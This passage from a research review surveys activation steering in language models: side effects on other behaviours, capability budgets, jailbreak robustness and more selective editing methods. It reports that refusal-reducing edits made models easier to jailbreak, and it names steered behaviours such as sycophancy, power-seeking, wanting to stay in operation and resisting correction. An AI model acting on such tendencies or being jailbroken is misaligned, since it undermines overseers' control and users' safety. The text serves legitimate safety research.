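Steering had some of its largest effects on social behaviours, such as sycophancy and describing oneself as human-like, and on moral and political judgement. Entanglement for these categories exceeded 10% in Llama and was about 5% in the other models, while for reasoning it stayed below 2%. The largest single loss on a social behaviour was 76%. Suppressing refusal lowered commonsense morality scores by up to 26% in one case but barely changed them in Qwen. Steering against hallucination moved political answers as much as 28% to the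 left in one model and 25% to the right in another.

Different vectors for the same target also had different side effects. In Llama, Siu and colleagues reduced one kind of hallucination, unsupported claims, both with contrastive activation addition and with a vector from principal component analysis. The model contradicted the text it was given more often under contrastive activation addition and less often under the other vector. A side effect of one vector is therefore weak evidence that the target behaviour depends on the behaviour that changed. No method was best throughout, and the researchers conclude that results depend on the combination of method, model and target.

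The low figures for reasoning mean that it changed little when other behaviours were edited. Nobody in this study tried to steer reasoning itself, so the results don't show whether a developer could edit it without disturbing those behaviours.

### Side effects that ordinary prompts don't reveal

Even a test of the right behaviour can miss a side effect if it uses the wrong prompts. Goyal and Daumé studied *overrefusal*, in which a model refuses harmless requests that sound dangerous, such as how to make a realistic prop knife for a play. They distinguish three requirements for a selective edit. *General specificity* means that the edit preserves fluency and unrelated abilities. *Control specificity* means that it preserves closely related behaviours, in this case refusing harmful requests. *Robust specificity* means that it also preserves those related behaviours on unusual prompts, including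 *jailbreaks*, which people write to get around a model's safeguards.

They tested five steering methods in four models. The table gives results for difference-in-means vectors, built with extra examples of the model refusing harmful requests so that the vector would preserve this behaviour:

| Model | Harmless requests answered | Safe replies to harmful requests | Safe replies to harmful requests with a jailbreak |
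|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 84% → 92% | 97% → 93% | 55% → 27% |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 84% → 94% | 88% → 86% | 60% → 44% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 68% → 100% | 95% → 87% | 92% → 77% |
| Gemma-2-2B | 63% → 81% | 92% → 96% | 60% → 44% |

These vectors caused no statistically significant loss of fluency, knowledge or mathematical ability. Safety on plain harmful requests also changed little, except in the smaller Llama model. However, all four models became much easier to jailbreak. Without testing for this, a researcher would probably have called the edit selective.

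Goyal and Daumé offer a plausible explanation. Adding a jailbreak to a harmful request moved its activations towards those of harmless requests, where the vector makes the model more likely to comply. If this explanation is right, no number of plain harmful requests would reveal the problem.

Changing the language of the prompt can have a milder effect of the same kind. In *Does Steering Break Your Model?*, Yang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) used vectors, prompts and fine-tuning to make Gemma-2-2B express chosen concepts in its answers. When they repeated the test with prompts in Chinese, Korean, Italian and Spanish, the concepts usually appeared about as strongly as in English, but for 11 of 13 methods the answers lost more of their relevance to the question.

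### Controls matched for general disruption

Researchers usually check for general disruption by adding random vectors of the same length as the steering vector, but two vectors of equal length can disturb a model by very different amounts. In *SteerCheck*, Luo, Liang and Xuan (2026) instead matched vectors by how much they shifted the model's next-token probabilities on unrelated prompts. They measured this shift with the *KL divergence*, which is 0 when two sets of probabilities are identical, and adjusted the strength of every vector until its divergence was between 0.09 and 0.11. For small edits, doubling a vector's strength roughly quadruples its divergence.

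The main test used a vector meant to reduce sycophancy in Qwen3-14B. It shifted the log-odds between two answers by an average of 4.23 in the intended direction. The 320 random directions averaged 1.12, or 26.5% of that. One in 20 of them produced more than half the vector's effect, but none matched it.

Most of the real vector's effect depended on its direction. The reversed vector shifted the log-odds by −3.90, so the effects of the vector and its reverse averaged only 0.17. If general disruption had caused a quarter of the real vector's effect, adding 1.12 whichever way the vector pointed, the average should have been 1.12. Yang and colleagues saw a related pattern in their survey of steering methods, where some weak edits improved unrelated scores and reversing the vector removed or reversed the gains.

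Luo and colleagues also used a stricter control, rebuilding the vector from the same examples after randomly swapping which answer in each pair counted as sycophantic. Four of the 320 rebuilt vectors beat the real one, so it failed the significance threshold of 0.01 that the researchers had set in advance. But the swapping had not removed the original direction very well. The four that beat the real vector all had a cosine above 0.8 with it, and a quarter of all the rebuilt vectors had a cosine of at least 0.5, so the researchers were partly comparing the vector with near copies of itself. A vector for switching from English to French passed every comparison in Qwen3-14B and DeepSeek-V2-Lite, which fits other evidence that language is one of the easier behaviours to isolate.

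Passing such controls would still not show that a vector reduces only sycophancy. Luo and colleagues took 64 facts and wrote two prompts for each, one from a user who had it wrong and one from a user who had it right. They tested two models and scored each in two ways. In all four results, steering raised the score when the user was wrong, but in three it lowered the score when the user was right. In those three, the edits apparently made the model oppose the user, much as Buchan's vector did. *Evaluating the Semantic Specificity of Representation Steering in Language Models* (2026) recommends a similar check for edits that seem to repair a model's reasoning. If the edit ruins the model's performance on related tasks that it already did well, it has probably just pushed the model towards one answer.

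### Judges, small models and overlapping definitions

Surveys of this size depend on language models as judges, because people can't score hundreds of thousands of replies on 67 scales. In Ong and colleagues' study, a judge from a different model family ranked the replies almost identically (rank correlation 0.93), but two language models may share the same biases. One of the researchers also corrected ratings that a language model had drafted, without seeing the judge's scores. The correlation between the judge's scores and the corrected ratings reached the target of 0.70 on only four of 15 behaviours, although these correlations are imprecise with only 20 replies per behaviour. Luo and colleagues had three people rate free-text answers and found that their automatic judge fell well short of the accuracy they had required. The overall patterns in the cross-effect matrices are therefore more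 trustworthy than any single cell.

All the main results also come from small open models with 14 billion parameters or fewer, far smaller than the systems most people use. Within this range, there is no sign yet that larger models separate behaviours better. Gemma-3-12B had more side effects than Gemma-3-4B, and the difference did not come from more sensitive measurement. Siu and colleagues found similar patterns of entanglement in Qwen models with 1.5, 3 and 7 billion parameters.

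Some side effects follow from how the behaviours are defined. A reply can't become both much more concise and much more thorough, so if steering one changes the other, that is not evidence of a shared representation. Ong and colleagues checked for this by finding pairs of behaviours that almost never scored high together in unsteered replies. These pairs made up 12 to 17% of the significant effects, about the same as their share of all pairs, so they do not explain why side effects were so common.

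That check would not catch every case. In two of the strongest effects in Gemma-3-4B, steering towards secure coding raised initiative by 0.92 points and steering towards minimal answers lowered it by 0.90. The scoring instructions define initiative as proactively offering things the user did not ask for. They define secure coding as adding defences proactively, which is nearly an example of initiative, and a minimal answer by definition includes nothing the user did not ask for. A developer should not count either effect as damage. The jailbreak results are harder to dismiss this way, because answering a question about a prop knife does not logically require a model to help someone build a bomb.

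## Capability tests under steering

A developer who steers a model has to choose how strongly to do it, because a weak edit may hardly change the behaviour and a strong one may ruin answers to unrelated questions. The developer needs to know how far steering can move the behaviour before some measured ability falls by more than a set amount.

The damage often appears suddenly. *Interpretable Steering of Large Language Models with Feature Guided Activation Additions* (2025) reports tests of steering vectors for anger, Christian evangelism and conspiracy theories at increasing strengths. Scores on two benchmarks mostly held steady at low strengths and then fell. Perplexity began to rise at about the same multiplier for every method.

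### The strongest edit within a budget

Raj turned the practical question into a selection rule and applied it to contrastive activation addition in Llama 2 7B, Llama 3.1 8B, Mistral 7B and Qwen2.5 7B. The seven behaviours were sycophancy, refusal, hallucination, accepting correction or shutdown, wanting to stay in operation, preferring immediate rewards, and cooperating with other AI systems. Raj measured each one with two-choice questions, as the average probability of the answer that showed the behaviour. The procedure had five steps:

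1. Choose the layer where steering up and steering down have the largest combined effect, looking only at the behaviour.
2. At that layer, try four strengths in each direction on three benchmarks: MMLU, ARC-Challenge (school science) and HellaSwag (picking the most plausible continuation of a short description).
3. For each strength α and benchmark k, compute a 95% confidence interval for the change in accuracy and take its lower end, Lₖ(α).
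4. Keep only the strengths for which Lₖ(α) ≥ −ε on all three benchmarks, where ε is a *capability budget* of 1, 3 or 5 percentage points. Of these, choose the one that changes the behaviour most. If none qualifies, leave the model unsteered.
5. Fix that choice and test it on new questions.

Suppose accuracy on MMLU falls by 1.5 points, with an interval from −2.8 to −0.2. The whole interval is within an allowed drop of 3 points, so the edit would pass at that limit, but it would fail at a limit of 1 point. Unlike in the theory-of-mind experiments, a small, noisy test makes an edit harder to approve here, because it widens the interval.

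Four models, seven behaviours and two directions gave 56 settings per budget. An edit passed if it still clearly changed the behaviour on new questions and stayed within the budget on new questions from all three benchmarks.

| Budget | Settings where the rule chose an edit | Edits that survived |
|---|---|---|
| 1 point | 24 of 56 | 9 (37.5%) |
| 3 points | 55 of 56 | 40 (72.7%) |
| 5 points | 56 of 56 | 43 (76.8%) |

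The behavioural effects were reliable. Across the 109 different edits chosen under any budget, the average gain was 12.5 points on the questions used for selection and 12.4 on new ones. Random vectors had average effects close to zero, even when Raj matched them for how much they disturbed unrelated text. Of the 24 edits chosen under the 1-point budget, 23 still changed the behaviour, but only nine stayed within the budget.

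These figures may understate what steering can do, because Raj chose each layer without looking at the benchmarks. A layer with a slightly weaker effect on the behaviour might have done much less harm. The benchmark that came closest to exceeding the budget was often MMLU in Llama 3.1 and HellaSwag in the other models, so a developer who checked only one of them could have approved an edit that lowered the score on the other.

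### Sampling error under the strictest budget

Some of the failures at 1 point probably come from the size of the tests. Suppose an edit changes whether the model is right on 4% of 1,500 questions, with as many answers improving as getting worse. The edit has done no net harm, but the standard error of the measured change is

√(0.04 / 1,500) ≈ 0.0052,

or 0.52 points. The lower end of a 95% interval is 1.96 standard errors below the measured change, which is 1.01 points. If the measured change is exactly zero, this harmless edit narrowly fails the 1-point budget. It has roughly an even chance of passing on one benchmark of this size, and it has to pass on three. Under a 3-point budget it would almost always pass.

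Selection makes this worse, because an edit may have barely qualified in the first round only because the questions happened to suit it, and that luck won't carry over to new questions. Raj acknowledges that low survival at 1 point may reflect wide confidence intervals as well as real losses. The result of 9 out of 24 is therefore weak evidence that most small edits lower scores by more than a point. The counts are also too small to rank the models. Four of Mistral's five edits survived under the 1-point budget, but under the 3-point budget its survival was the lowest of the four models, at 8 out of 14.

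### Losses outside the protected tests

Raj then ran two tests on the edits chosen under the 3-point budget, neither of which had been used to select them. Accuracy on GSM8K, a set of school maths problems, fell by 10.24 points on average. Perplexity on encyclopaedia text rose by 6.63%, so the model typically gave the correct next token about 6% less probability. Both losses tended to grow with the dose.

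The maths result is less certain than its size suggests. Only 14 of the 56 conditions showed a clear fall. With 64 questions, a fall of 10 points means six or seven fewer correct answers, which can easily happen by chance. The average is more convincing than any single condition, but every condition used the same 64 questions, so an unlucky set would have affected all of them.

The loss on GSM8K, even if real, may come from the test's format rather than from these behaviours sharing more with mathematics than with general knowledge. On the three protected benchmarks, the model only has to choose between given answers. On GSM8K it has to write its own, usually over several steps, with steering applied at every token, so an early mistake can make the final answer wrong. The steered model that lost marks on ARC-Easy because it failed to state its answers properly had a related problem. Scoring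 the maths problems as multiple-choice questions would help to show whether the format or shared representations caused the loss.

Free text also exposed failures of the behavioural edits themselves. Raj gave the models 24 open questions for each of three behaviours, and a language model that didn't know which replies were steered scored them from 0 to 4:

| Behaviour | Steered against it | Unsteered | Steered towards it |
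|---|---|---|---|
| Sycophancy | 1.35 | 2.29 | 2.77 |
| Refusal | 2.25 | 2.62 | 2.51 |
| Hallucination | 2.08 | 1.86 | 2.08 |

Only sycophancy moved as intended in both directions. Steering against refusal reduced it, but steering towards refusal did not increase it. Steering in either direction made hallucination slightly worse. Nobody checked the judge against human ratings, so the smaller differences may mean little.

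The table also leaves out the worst replies. Llama 3.1 didn't finish within 4,096 tokens on seven of the 24 refusal questions when steered against refusal, and on five of the 24 hallucination questions when steered towards hallucination. Raj excluded those questions for that model. Both edits had met the 3-point budget when Raj selected them, yet few people would say that a model had kept its abilities if it left more than a fifth of its answers unfinished.

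A finding that steering preserves a model's capabilities applies only to the tests used. In their survey of steering methods, Yang and colleagues likewise found that the ranking of methods depended on which side effect they measured. A developer should test the model on the tasks it will do, and in the same format.

### Cross-effects at a fixed dose

The budgets did not protect other behaviours either. Raj steered each of the seven behaviours and measured the other six, at seven depths in every model, which gave 1,176 cross-effects. The added vector was always 20% as long as a typical activation at that layer, so differences in steering strength could not explain the results.

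The cosine similarity between two directions had a rank correlation of 0.29 with the cross-effect. When Raj ignored the signs and compared only sizes, the correlation was 0.04, indistinguishable from zero. Cosine similarity therefore weakly predicted whether a second behaviour would rise or fall, but did not usefully predict by how much. It was also a poor predictor of side effects in the larger survey by Ong and colleagues.

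Depth mattered more, with an average cross-effect of 3.6 points about 42% of the way through the network and between 0.6 and 1.6 points at the other depths. In the two Llama models and Mistral, most of the layers Raj had chosen for steering were at or near the 42% mark. Steering may therefore affect other behaviours most in the layers where it works best.

### Why strong steering harms unrelated abilities

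An edit might damage arithmetic because the behaviour and arithmetic share a representation, or because it pushes the activations into a region that ordinary text never reaches, where the later layers work badly. In the second case, almost any large edit would harm arithmetic, so the damage would be little evidence of whether the behaviour and arithmetic can be separated.

Xu, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Why Steering Works*, argue for the second explanation. They compare two matching answers, one with the behaviour and one without. *Preference* is the log of the ratio between their probabilities, while *utility* depends on the sum. Suppose an unsteered model gives a probability of 0.2 to the answer with the behaviour and 0.6 to the other. An edit that swaps these probabilities changes the preference but leaves the sum at 0.8. A stronger edit might reduce them to 0.09 and 0.01. The answer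 with the behaviour is then nine times as likely as the other, but 90% of the probability has gone to other outputs, which may be nonsense.

In Gemma-2-9B and Qwen-2.5-7B, preference rose almost in proportion to the strength of the edit and then levelled off. Utility was highest near zero strength and fell in both directions. Xu and colleagues explain this by assuming that normal activations lie near a low-dimensional surface, or *manifold*, and that the rest of the network becomes less reliable as an activation moves away from it. For a positive strength m, they model the remaining reliability as

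D(m) = (1 + (m − m₊)² / L₊)^(−p₊),

where m₊ is the strength at which the edited activation meets the surface again, and L₊ and p₊ control how quickly reliability falls on either side of that point.

Curves based on this formula fitted the measurements closely, usually explaining more than 95% of the variation. This supports the explanation only modestly, because the formula has three adjustable numbers for each direction of steering, and many other smooth curves would probably fit equally well. Xu and colleagues did not measure how far the activations were from the surface. They also assumed that the steering vector has almost no component along the direction for utility. This assumption rules out direct overlap between behaviour and ability, so the model's good fit can't be evidence against such overlap.

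Mishra, Khashabi and Liu (2026) proved in *Steered LLM Activations are Non-Surjective* that a steered activation almost surely matches no activation that any prompt could produce. Because prompt length is limited, a model can read only finitely many prompts, and each produces one activation at a given layer and token. The activations that prompts can produce are therefore isolated points in a continuous space, and steering that shifts an activation away from one of these points will almost certainly not land on another.

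The proof treats the squared distance between a steered activation and a natural one as a function of the model's weights. This function is *real-analytic*, meaning that near every point it equals its Taylor series. Such a function is either zero everywhere or zero only on a set of weights with probability zero. Mishra and colleagues rule out the first possibility by constructing weights for which the distance is positive.

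The theorem needs several assumptions:

- The network uses smooth activation functions such as GELU, which excludes ReLU.
- The weights start at random values and then go through a finite number of training steps.
- For a difference-in-means vector, each group has at least two examples, the examples vary in length, and there is no position where every example in a group has the same token.

Taken literally, the last condition excludes prompts in a standard chat format, because they all start with the same marker. The proof seems to need only a weaker condition. The theorem also assumes exact arithmetic, whereas computers round numbers.

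A more important limitation is that the theorem covers only exact matches. It applies equally to a tiny, harmless edit and to one that destroys the model, so it can't explain why the second does more damage. Explaining that would require knowing how far each steered activation is from the nearest natural one, and Mishra and colleagues leave near matches to future work. In their experiments on three models with about a billion parameters or fewer, steered activations were clearly separated from every natural activation they tried. The closest match usually still came from the original prompt.

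*Manifold Steering Reveals the Shared Geometry of Neural Network Representation and Behavior* (2026) provides better evidence that leaving the usual region matters. Its experiments used questions such as "What is four days after Monday?" In a model that places the days of the week on a circle, a straight line between two days cuts across the inside, where no day lies. Steering along a curve fitted to the natural activations moved the answers smoothly from one day to the next, while steering along a straight line produced answers much less like the model's normal ones. This shows that the path of an edit affects the steered answers, but the experiment did not measure losses on unrelated tasks.

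A fairly simple experiment could test how much of the lost ability is general damage. Researchers could add random vectors at the same strength as a real steering vector and test the model's mathematics. If scores fell as far, the loss would have little to do with the steered behaviour. Raj added random vectors but reports only their effect on behaviour. Armstrong's ablations are a clear case of general damage, since leaving the first token unablated prevented most of the loss, but other edits may cause harm in other ways.

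### Predicting the outcome from the first few tokens

If the usable range differs between behaviours, a developer would like to find it without generating and scoring thousands of replies. For *When is Your LLM Steerable?*, Fan, Cheng and colleagues (2026) collected 1.4 million steered replies from three models with roughly 2 to 3 billion parameters, using 150 concepts, 50 prompts and many steering strengths. A judge labelled each reply as under-steered if the concept was missing, over-steered if it was incoherent or off the point, and successful otherwise.

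Success rose and then fell as steering became stronger. Averaged over all strengths, only 11 to 23% of replies succeeded, depending on the model and the kind of vector. The best strength and the width of the usable range varied a lot between concepts and somewhat less between prompts.

To predict the label, Fan and colleagues let the steered model write its first few tokens, then ran the same text through the unsteered model. Any difference between the two sets of activations must come from the edit. They trained a set of decision trees on summaries of these differences across several layers. They measured accuracy with macro-F1, which weights the three outcomes equally and equals 1 for perfect predictions. With difference-in-means vectors, the trees scored about 0.8 on concepts from the training data and 0.72 on new ones. They correctly classified 87 to 93% of over-steered replies but often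 misclassified successful replies as under-steered.

Trying only the 20 strengths predicted to be most promising for each prompt found a successful reply about 98% as often as trying every strength, while generating 11% as many tokens. A reply counted as successful if it was coherent and contained the concept. An edit could pass this test and still lower the model's score on school maths by 10 points, so a developer would also need to run capability tests at the chosen strength.

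Simple features of format, such as emojis or capital letters, were the hardest to steer. In Gemma-2-2B with difference-in-means vectors, steering succeeded 12% of the time for these features, compared with 27% for personas and topics, and the order was the same in the other models. This seems to conflict with the proposed hierarchy, which treats surface habits as the easy cases. However, the experiment measured how easily steering produced each concept, and a habit could be hard to steer but still separable from the model's capabilities.

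### Larger models and the narrowing range

Steering might also become less useful as models improve. An online post, *Steering Might Stop Working Soon*, describes an attempt to make Gemma 3 models of several sizes give a false answer about the caracara, a kind of falcon. The author subtracted the activation for "hawk" from the activation for "owl" in a sentence about the bird, added the difference at various strengths, and asked what type of bird a caracara is. The author tested capability with five simple Python problems.

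The smaller models began answering "owl" while they could still write code. The larger ones became incoherent before they gave the false answer, so no steering strength was usable. On two more questions, one about geography and one about planets, the range of usable strengths again narrowed with size across the three smallest models.

This very small experiment used three facts, five coding problems and vectors each made from a single pair of words. The author suspects that larger models store well-known facts more redundantly, which would make a false fact harder to induce than a change of tone. Commenters on the post suggested steering at more layers and using better vectors. One reported no clear decline with a different method in Gemma 3 models of up to 12 billion parameters.

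Two other papers report results consistent with the post. *Scaling laws for activation steering with Llama 2 models and refusal mechanisms* (2025) reports that steering changed refusal less in larger Llama 2 models. McKenzie, Pepper and colleagues (2026), in *Endogenous Resistance to Activation Steering in Language Models*, found that models sometimes recover while steering is still active, writing something like "wait, that's not right" and returning to the topic. Llama-3.3-70B did this in 3.8% of cases, and smaller models did it less often.

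With a recovery rate of 3.8%, steering still controls the output most of the time. Lu and colleagues changed the character of a 70-billion-parameter model, and Srivastav could fully switch the language of all four of the larger models tested at every layer. The narrowing of the usable range may therefore be specific to false facts or to crude vectors. Raj's four models all have 7 or 8 billion parameters, so their capability budgets can't show whether the range shrinks with size.

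## Whether more selective methods lower the cost

Suppose two methods change a behaviour equally, but one lowers a model's maths score by 10 points and the other by 2. At least 8 of the 10 points then came from the first method rather than from any necessary link between the behaviour and mathematics. The smallest drop that any known method causes for the same change in behaviour is an upper limit on how entangled the behaviour and mathematics are, and a better method might lower that limit.

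Less harm to other abilities does not show that a method is more selective if it also changes the behaviour less, because the method it is compared with might do just as little harm at a lower strength. Researchers therefore need to compare the harm at an equal effect on the behaviour, unless one method changes the behaviour more and still does less harm. The jointly trained gates for language and a second behaviour met this condition, as they improved control and preserved more knowledge than constant steering strengths did.

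### Sparse features and plain prompts

*Mind the Performance Gap* (Sprejer, Stanchi and colleagues, 2026) compares prompting with Auto Steer, a tool from the company Goodfire. Given a request such as "be funny", Auto Steer generates examples with and without the behaviour, finds sparse-autoencoder features that distinguish them, and changes those features' values while the model runs.

The researchers tested 14 behaviours in two Llama models. The models reasoned in writing through 171 MMLU questions, and a language model scored their replies for behaviour and coherence, with 5 as the highest score:

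| Model | Method | Behaviour | Coherence | MMLU accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 8B | None | 2.78 | 4.57 | 64.1% |
| Llama 8B | Prompt | 2.98 | 4.63 | 66.2% |
| Llama 8B | Auto Steer | 3.34 | 2.24 | 46.3% |
| Llama 8B | Both | 3.86 | 2.52 | 52.9% |
| Llama 70B | None | 3.09 | 4.95 | 85.5% |
| Llama 70B | Prompt | 3.11 | 4.95 | 86.9% |
| Llama 70B | Auto Steer | 3.57 | 3.89 | 73.4% |
| Llama 70B | Both | 3.33 | 4.41 | 79.0% |

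Sprejer and colleagues argue that the steering mechanism caused most of the loss, because prompts asking for the same behaviours did no harm. But the prompts hardly changed the behaviour, so they would naturally have almost no side effects. In the 70B model, they raised the behaviour score by 0.02 points, compared with 0.48 for Auto Steer.

Combining the two methods gives better evidence. In the 8B model, adding the prompt to Auto Steer strengthened the behaviour and raised accuracy from 46.3% to 52.9%, so Auto Steer alone must have reduced accuracy more than was necessary to produce that much of the behaviour. In the 70B model, the combination had about half of Auto Steer's effect and about half of its accuracy loss, which could also result from applying Auto Steer more weakly.

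The loss also depended on the behaviour. The 8B model scored about 61% when Auto Steer made it concise or persuasive, but 25%, the same as guessing, when Auto Steer made it educational. Some of these losses may come from formatting errors, because the researchers counted a reply without a properly marked answer as wrong. They also tested only the strength that Goodfire recommends, so a weaker setting might have worked much better.

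Yang and colleagues made a fairer comparison in their survey of 23 methods on two Gemma 2 models. They plotted average side effects against how clearly the answers expressed a chosen concept. Any activation method that expressed the concept more clearly than a prompt written by a language model also had larger side effects.

At the settings they chose for Gemma-2-2B, several methods happened to have similar effects, which makes their costs easier to compare. All three measures in this table use a scale from 0 to 2:

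| Method | Gain in concept | Loss of relevance | Loss of fluency |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt written by a language model | 0.96 | 0.11 | 0.01 |
| RePS, a trained edit | 0.92 | 0.48 | 0.17 |
| HyperSteer, a network that generates edits | 0.79 | 0.34 | 0.16 |
| S-PSR, an edit trained to imitate a prompt | 0.78 | 0.59 | 0.38 |
| Fixed prompt template | 0.77 | 0.30 | 0.02 |
| Difference-in-means vector | 0.31 | 0.27 | 0.26 |

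RePS had almost the same effect as the best prompt but reduced relevance more than four times as much, so most of that loss was avoidable. The difference-in-means vector had a much smaller effect than the best prompt and still reduced relevance more. Many of the experiments on side effects used this kind of vector, so they may have overstated how entangled the behaviours are with other abilities.

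### How a prompt differs from a constant vector

A prompt might change behaviour through a different mechanism from a steering vector. If so, the small loss of capability under prompting would show that the behaviour and the capability can coexist, but not that anyone can separate them by editing activations.

Heyman and Vandeputte (2026), in *Steer Like the LLM*, studied this by treating a prompt as an edit. They took a reply that a model had written under an instruction, then ran the same reply through the model with and without the instruction. Subtracting the activations gives the effect of the instruction, Δᵢ, at each token i:

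h'ᵢ = hᵢ + Δᵢ.

Ordinary steering adds the same vector, αv, at every token. But when a prompt told the model to be sycophantic, Δᵢ was large at some tokens of the reply and close to zero at others. A constant vector therefore disturbs many tokens that a prompt leaves almost unchanged.

Heyman and Vandeputte then trained edits to imitate prompts, using the formula

h'ᵢ = hᵢ + α ReLU(w·hᵢ + b)v.

Here w and b are trained values that set the steering strength at each token based on its activation. On three benchmarks, these edits beat existing steering methods, especially among coherent replies. So some of the usual damage probably comes from steering every token equally, but the researchers also trained the direction v, which may explain part of the improvement.

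Steering methods that imitate a prompt still have larger side effects than prompting itself. In Yang and colleagues' survey, a version that edits every layer raised the concept score by 1.31 points, more than the best prompt did, but it lowered relevance by 0.48 points, compared with 0.11 for the prompt.

### Persona vectors during and after training

How much steering harms a model's other abilities can also depend on when researchers apply it. Anthropic's *Persona vectors* (2025) describes difference-in-means directions for traits such as "evil", sycophancy and a tendency to make things up. The researchers fine-tuned Qwen 2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B on data that induced these traits. Even a set of wrong answers to maths problems induced all three.

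Subtracting a trait's vector while the fine-tuned model generated text weakened the trait but lowered MMLU scores. Adding the vector during fine-tuning instead, and leaving it out afterwards, limited the trait's growth with little or no loss on MMLU.

Adding a bad trait during training can help prevent a model from learning it. Suppose the model could most easily produce the training data with a reading of 5 along the sycophancy direction, and it starts with a reading of 1. Ordinary training would change the weights to raise the reading by 4. If the researchers add the 4 with a vector instead, the weights need little change in that direction. Once they remove the vector, the reading returns to about 1. Anthropic compares this to a vaccine.

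After this treatment, the model takes the MMLU test with no vector added to its activations, which probably explains why it keeps its scores. This suggests that the loss under ordinary steering came from the edit, not from having less of the trait. However, preventing a trait is a different task from removing one a model already has, and the comparison is fair only if both methods leave the trait equally weak.

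### Steering only selected attention heads

Another way to reduce the cost is to edit fewer parts of the model. Genadi, Nwadike and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophancy Hides Linearly in the Attention Heads*, asked two small models factual questions and then said, "I don't think that's right, are you sure?" They trained linear probes on different components to detect when a model had abandoned a correct answer, then steered against the probe's direction. The researchers applied this edit either to the residual stream or to only the attention heads where the probes were most accurate:

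| Model | Method | Correct answers abandoned | First answers correct | Answers correct after challenge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3-4B | None | 40.7% | 52.4% | 42.6% |
| Gemma-3-4B | Prompt to stay truthful | 40.7% | 62.8% | 48.1% |
| Gemma-3-4B | Residual stream | 41.2% | 51.8% | 46.9% |
| Gemma-3-4B | Selected heads | 34.4% | 54.8% | 53.6% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | None | 51.7% | 51.8% | 37.2% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | Prompt to stay truthful | 37.5% | 58.5% | 48.2% |
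| Llama-3.2-3B | Residual stream | 44.2% | 52.4% | 39.0% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | Selected heads | 25.0% | 51.2% | 49.3% |

Editing the selected heads reduced sycophancy most and hardly changed the accuracy of first answers. The improvement is convincing in Llama but less so in Gemma. The percentages fit a test of about 164 questions. If so, Gemma abandoned about 35 correct answers before the edit and about 31 after it, a difference that could easily be chance.

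The edit does not seem to have made the models much less likely to correct a wrong answer when challenged. Based on the figures in the table, the share of all questions on which a model replaced a wrong first answer with a correct one fell from about 12% to 11% in Llama and rose from about 12% to 18% in Gemma.

The residual-stream edits reduced sycophancy much less than the head edits, or not at all, so the comparison does not show that editing heads does less damage to other abilities for the same reduction. In Llama, random vectors in the attention heads lowered the sycophancy rate to 42.7%, slightly below the rate with the residual-stream edit. A stronger edit to the residual stream might have reduced sycophancy further, but the researchers found that such edits often degraded the text and had inconsistent effects. They did not test for side effects on style or other behaviours.

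Genadi and colleagues found some evidence that resistance to pressure can be separated from factual knowledge. In Gemma, steering along a direction for truthful answers improved accuracy but did not reduce how often the model abandoned its answers. Steering along the sycophancy direction made the model abandon its answers less often and left accuracy roughly intact.

### Keeping attention on the important tokens

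Attention heads choose which earlier tokens to use by comparing vectors. A head computes a *query* for the current token and a *key* for each earlier one, and a larger dot product between them means more attention. Luo, Espinosa Zarlenga and Jamnik (2026), in *Don't Lose Focus*, studied steering that adds a vector r to the query with strength λ. This changes the attention score of token j by

λ(r·kⱼ)/√d,

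where kⱼ is the token's key and d is the length of the query vector. If every score rose equally, the head's attention would stay the same, so only differences between the changes matter. For tokens a and b, the difference is

λ r·(kₐ − k_b)/√d.

The researchers use *focus tokens* to mean the few tokens that receive most of a head's attention, and *tail tokens* to mean the rest. They found that steering often moved attention from focus tokens to tail tokens. For example, a model steered towards seeking power said that the price of a pizza was missing from a maths problem, although the problem stated it.

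Their method, SKOP, finds the main directions in which the keys of focus tokens differ from those of tail tokens. If the columns of U are unit vectors along these directions, all at right angles to one another, the method removes them from the steering vector:

r' = r − UUᵀr.

SKOP does this only in the 20% of heads where steering is most likely to move attention away from focus tokens. The other heads use the original vector. These are the results for Llama-3.1-8B, with the three behaviours scored from 1 to 4:

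| Measure | Unsteered | Ordinary query steering | SKOP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Power-seeking | 1.83 | 2.55 | 2.51 |
| Wealth-seeking | 1.71 | 2.06 | 2.10 |
| Accepting correction | 1.94 | 3.22 | 3.19 |
| Truthfulness | 46.1 | 66.1 | 65.9 |
| IFBench (following instructions) | 26.2% | 11.5% | 25.0% |
| ARC-Challenge | 66.3% | 34.2% | 65.0% |
| HellaSwag | 70.5% | 38.3% | 65.2% |
| GSM8K | 75.2% | 22.5% | 66.6% |

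Ordinary query steering and SKOP changed the behaviours almost equally, so their effects on other abilities can be compared fairly. Average accuracy on the four capability tests fell by 32.9 points with ordinary query steering and 4.1 with SKOP, so SKOP avoided about 88% of the loss.

However, that percentage depends on an unusually harmful baseline. Luo and colleagues steered every layer and head, at the strength with the greatest effect on the behaviour. They also applied contrastive activation addition at every layer, which lowered GSM8K accuracy by 61 points. The single-layer edits that Raj chose under a capability budget lowered it by about 10 points on average, though the two sets of edits were not matched for their effect on behaviour. A developer who already steers cautiously would probably gain less from SKOP.

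Some of the overlap also seems to be in the model itself. An attempt to prevent nearly all changes in attention eliminated most of the steering effect, even though it removed directions responsible for only 20% of the variation in the keys. The steered behaviours evidently use many of the same directions as the model's usual attention. SKOP succeeds because it protects only the division of attention between focus and tail tokens, so steering can still move attention within each group.

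SKOP reduces the accuracy lost to steering on long prompts but does not eliminate it. In a test where the model had to find information in 16,000 tokens of text while putting its answer in quotation marks, it found the information 97.8% of the time without steering, 72.6% with ordinary query steering and 88.2% with SKOP. At 1,000 tokens, all three exceeded 99%, so a test using only short prompts would have missed the loss.

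### Gates on individual dimensions

A steering vector normally changes every number in an activation, including numbers that have little to do with the behaviour. Fereidouni, Sajjad and colleagues (2026), in *GAPS*, added a gate to each number, or dimension, so that steering changes only some of them:

h' = h + α g(h) (s ⊙ p(h)) ⊙ v.

The symbol ⊙ means multiplying two lists number by number. The factor g(h) comes from earlier methods and sets how strongly to steer at the current token. The lists s and p(h) contain only ones and zeros:

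- s is 1 for dimensions whose values reliably differ between examples with and without the unwanted behaviour. With 700 examples of each kind, the AUROC has to be below about 0.39 or above 0.61.
- p(h) is 1 for dimensions whose current value is more typical of the unwanted examples than of the others. Steering therefore leaves a dimension alone if it already looks normal.

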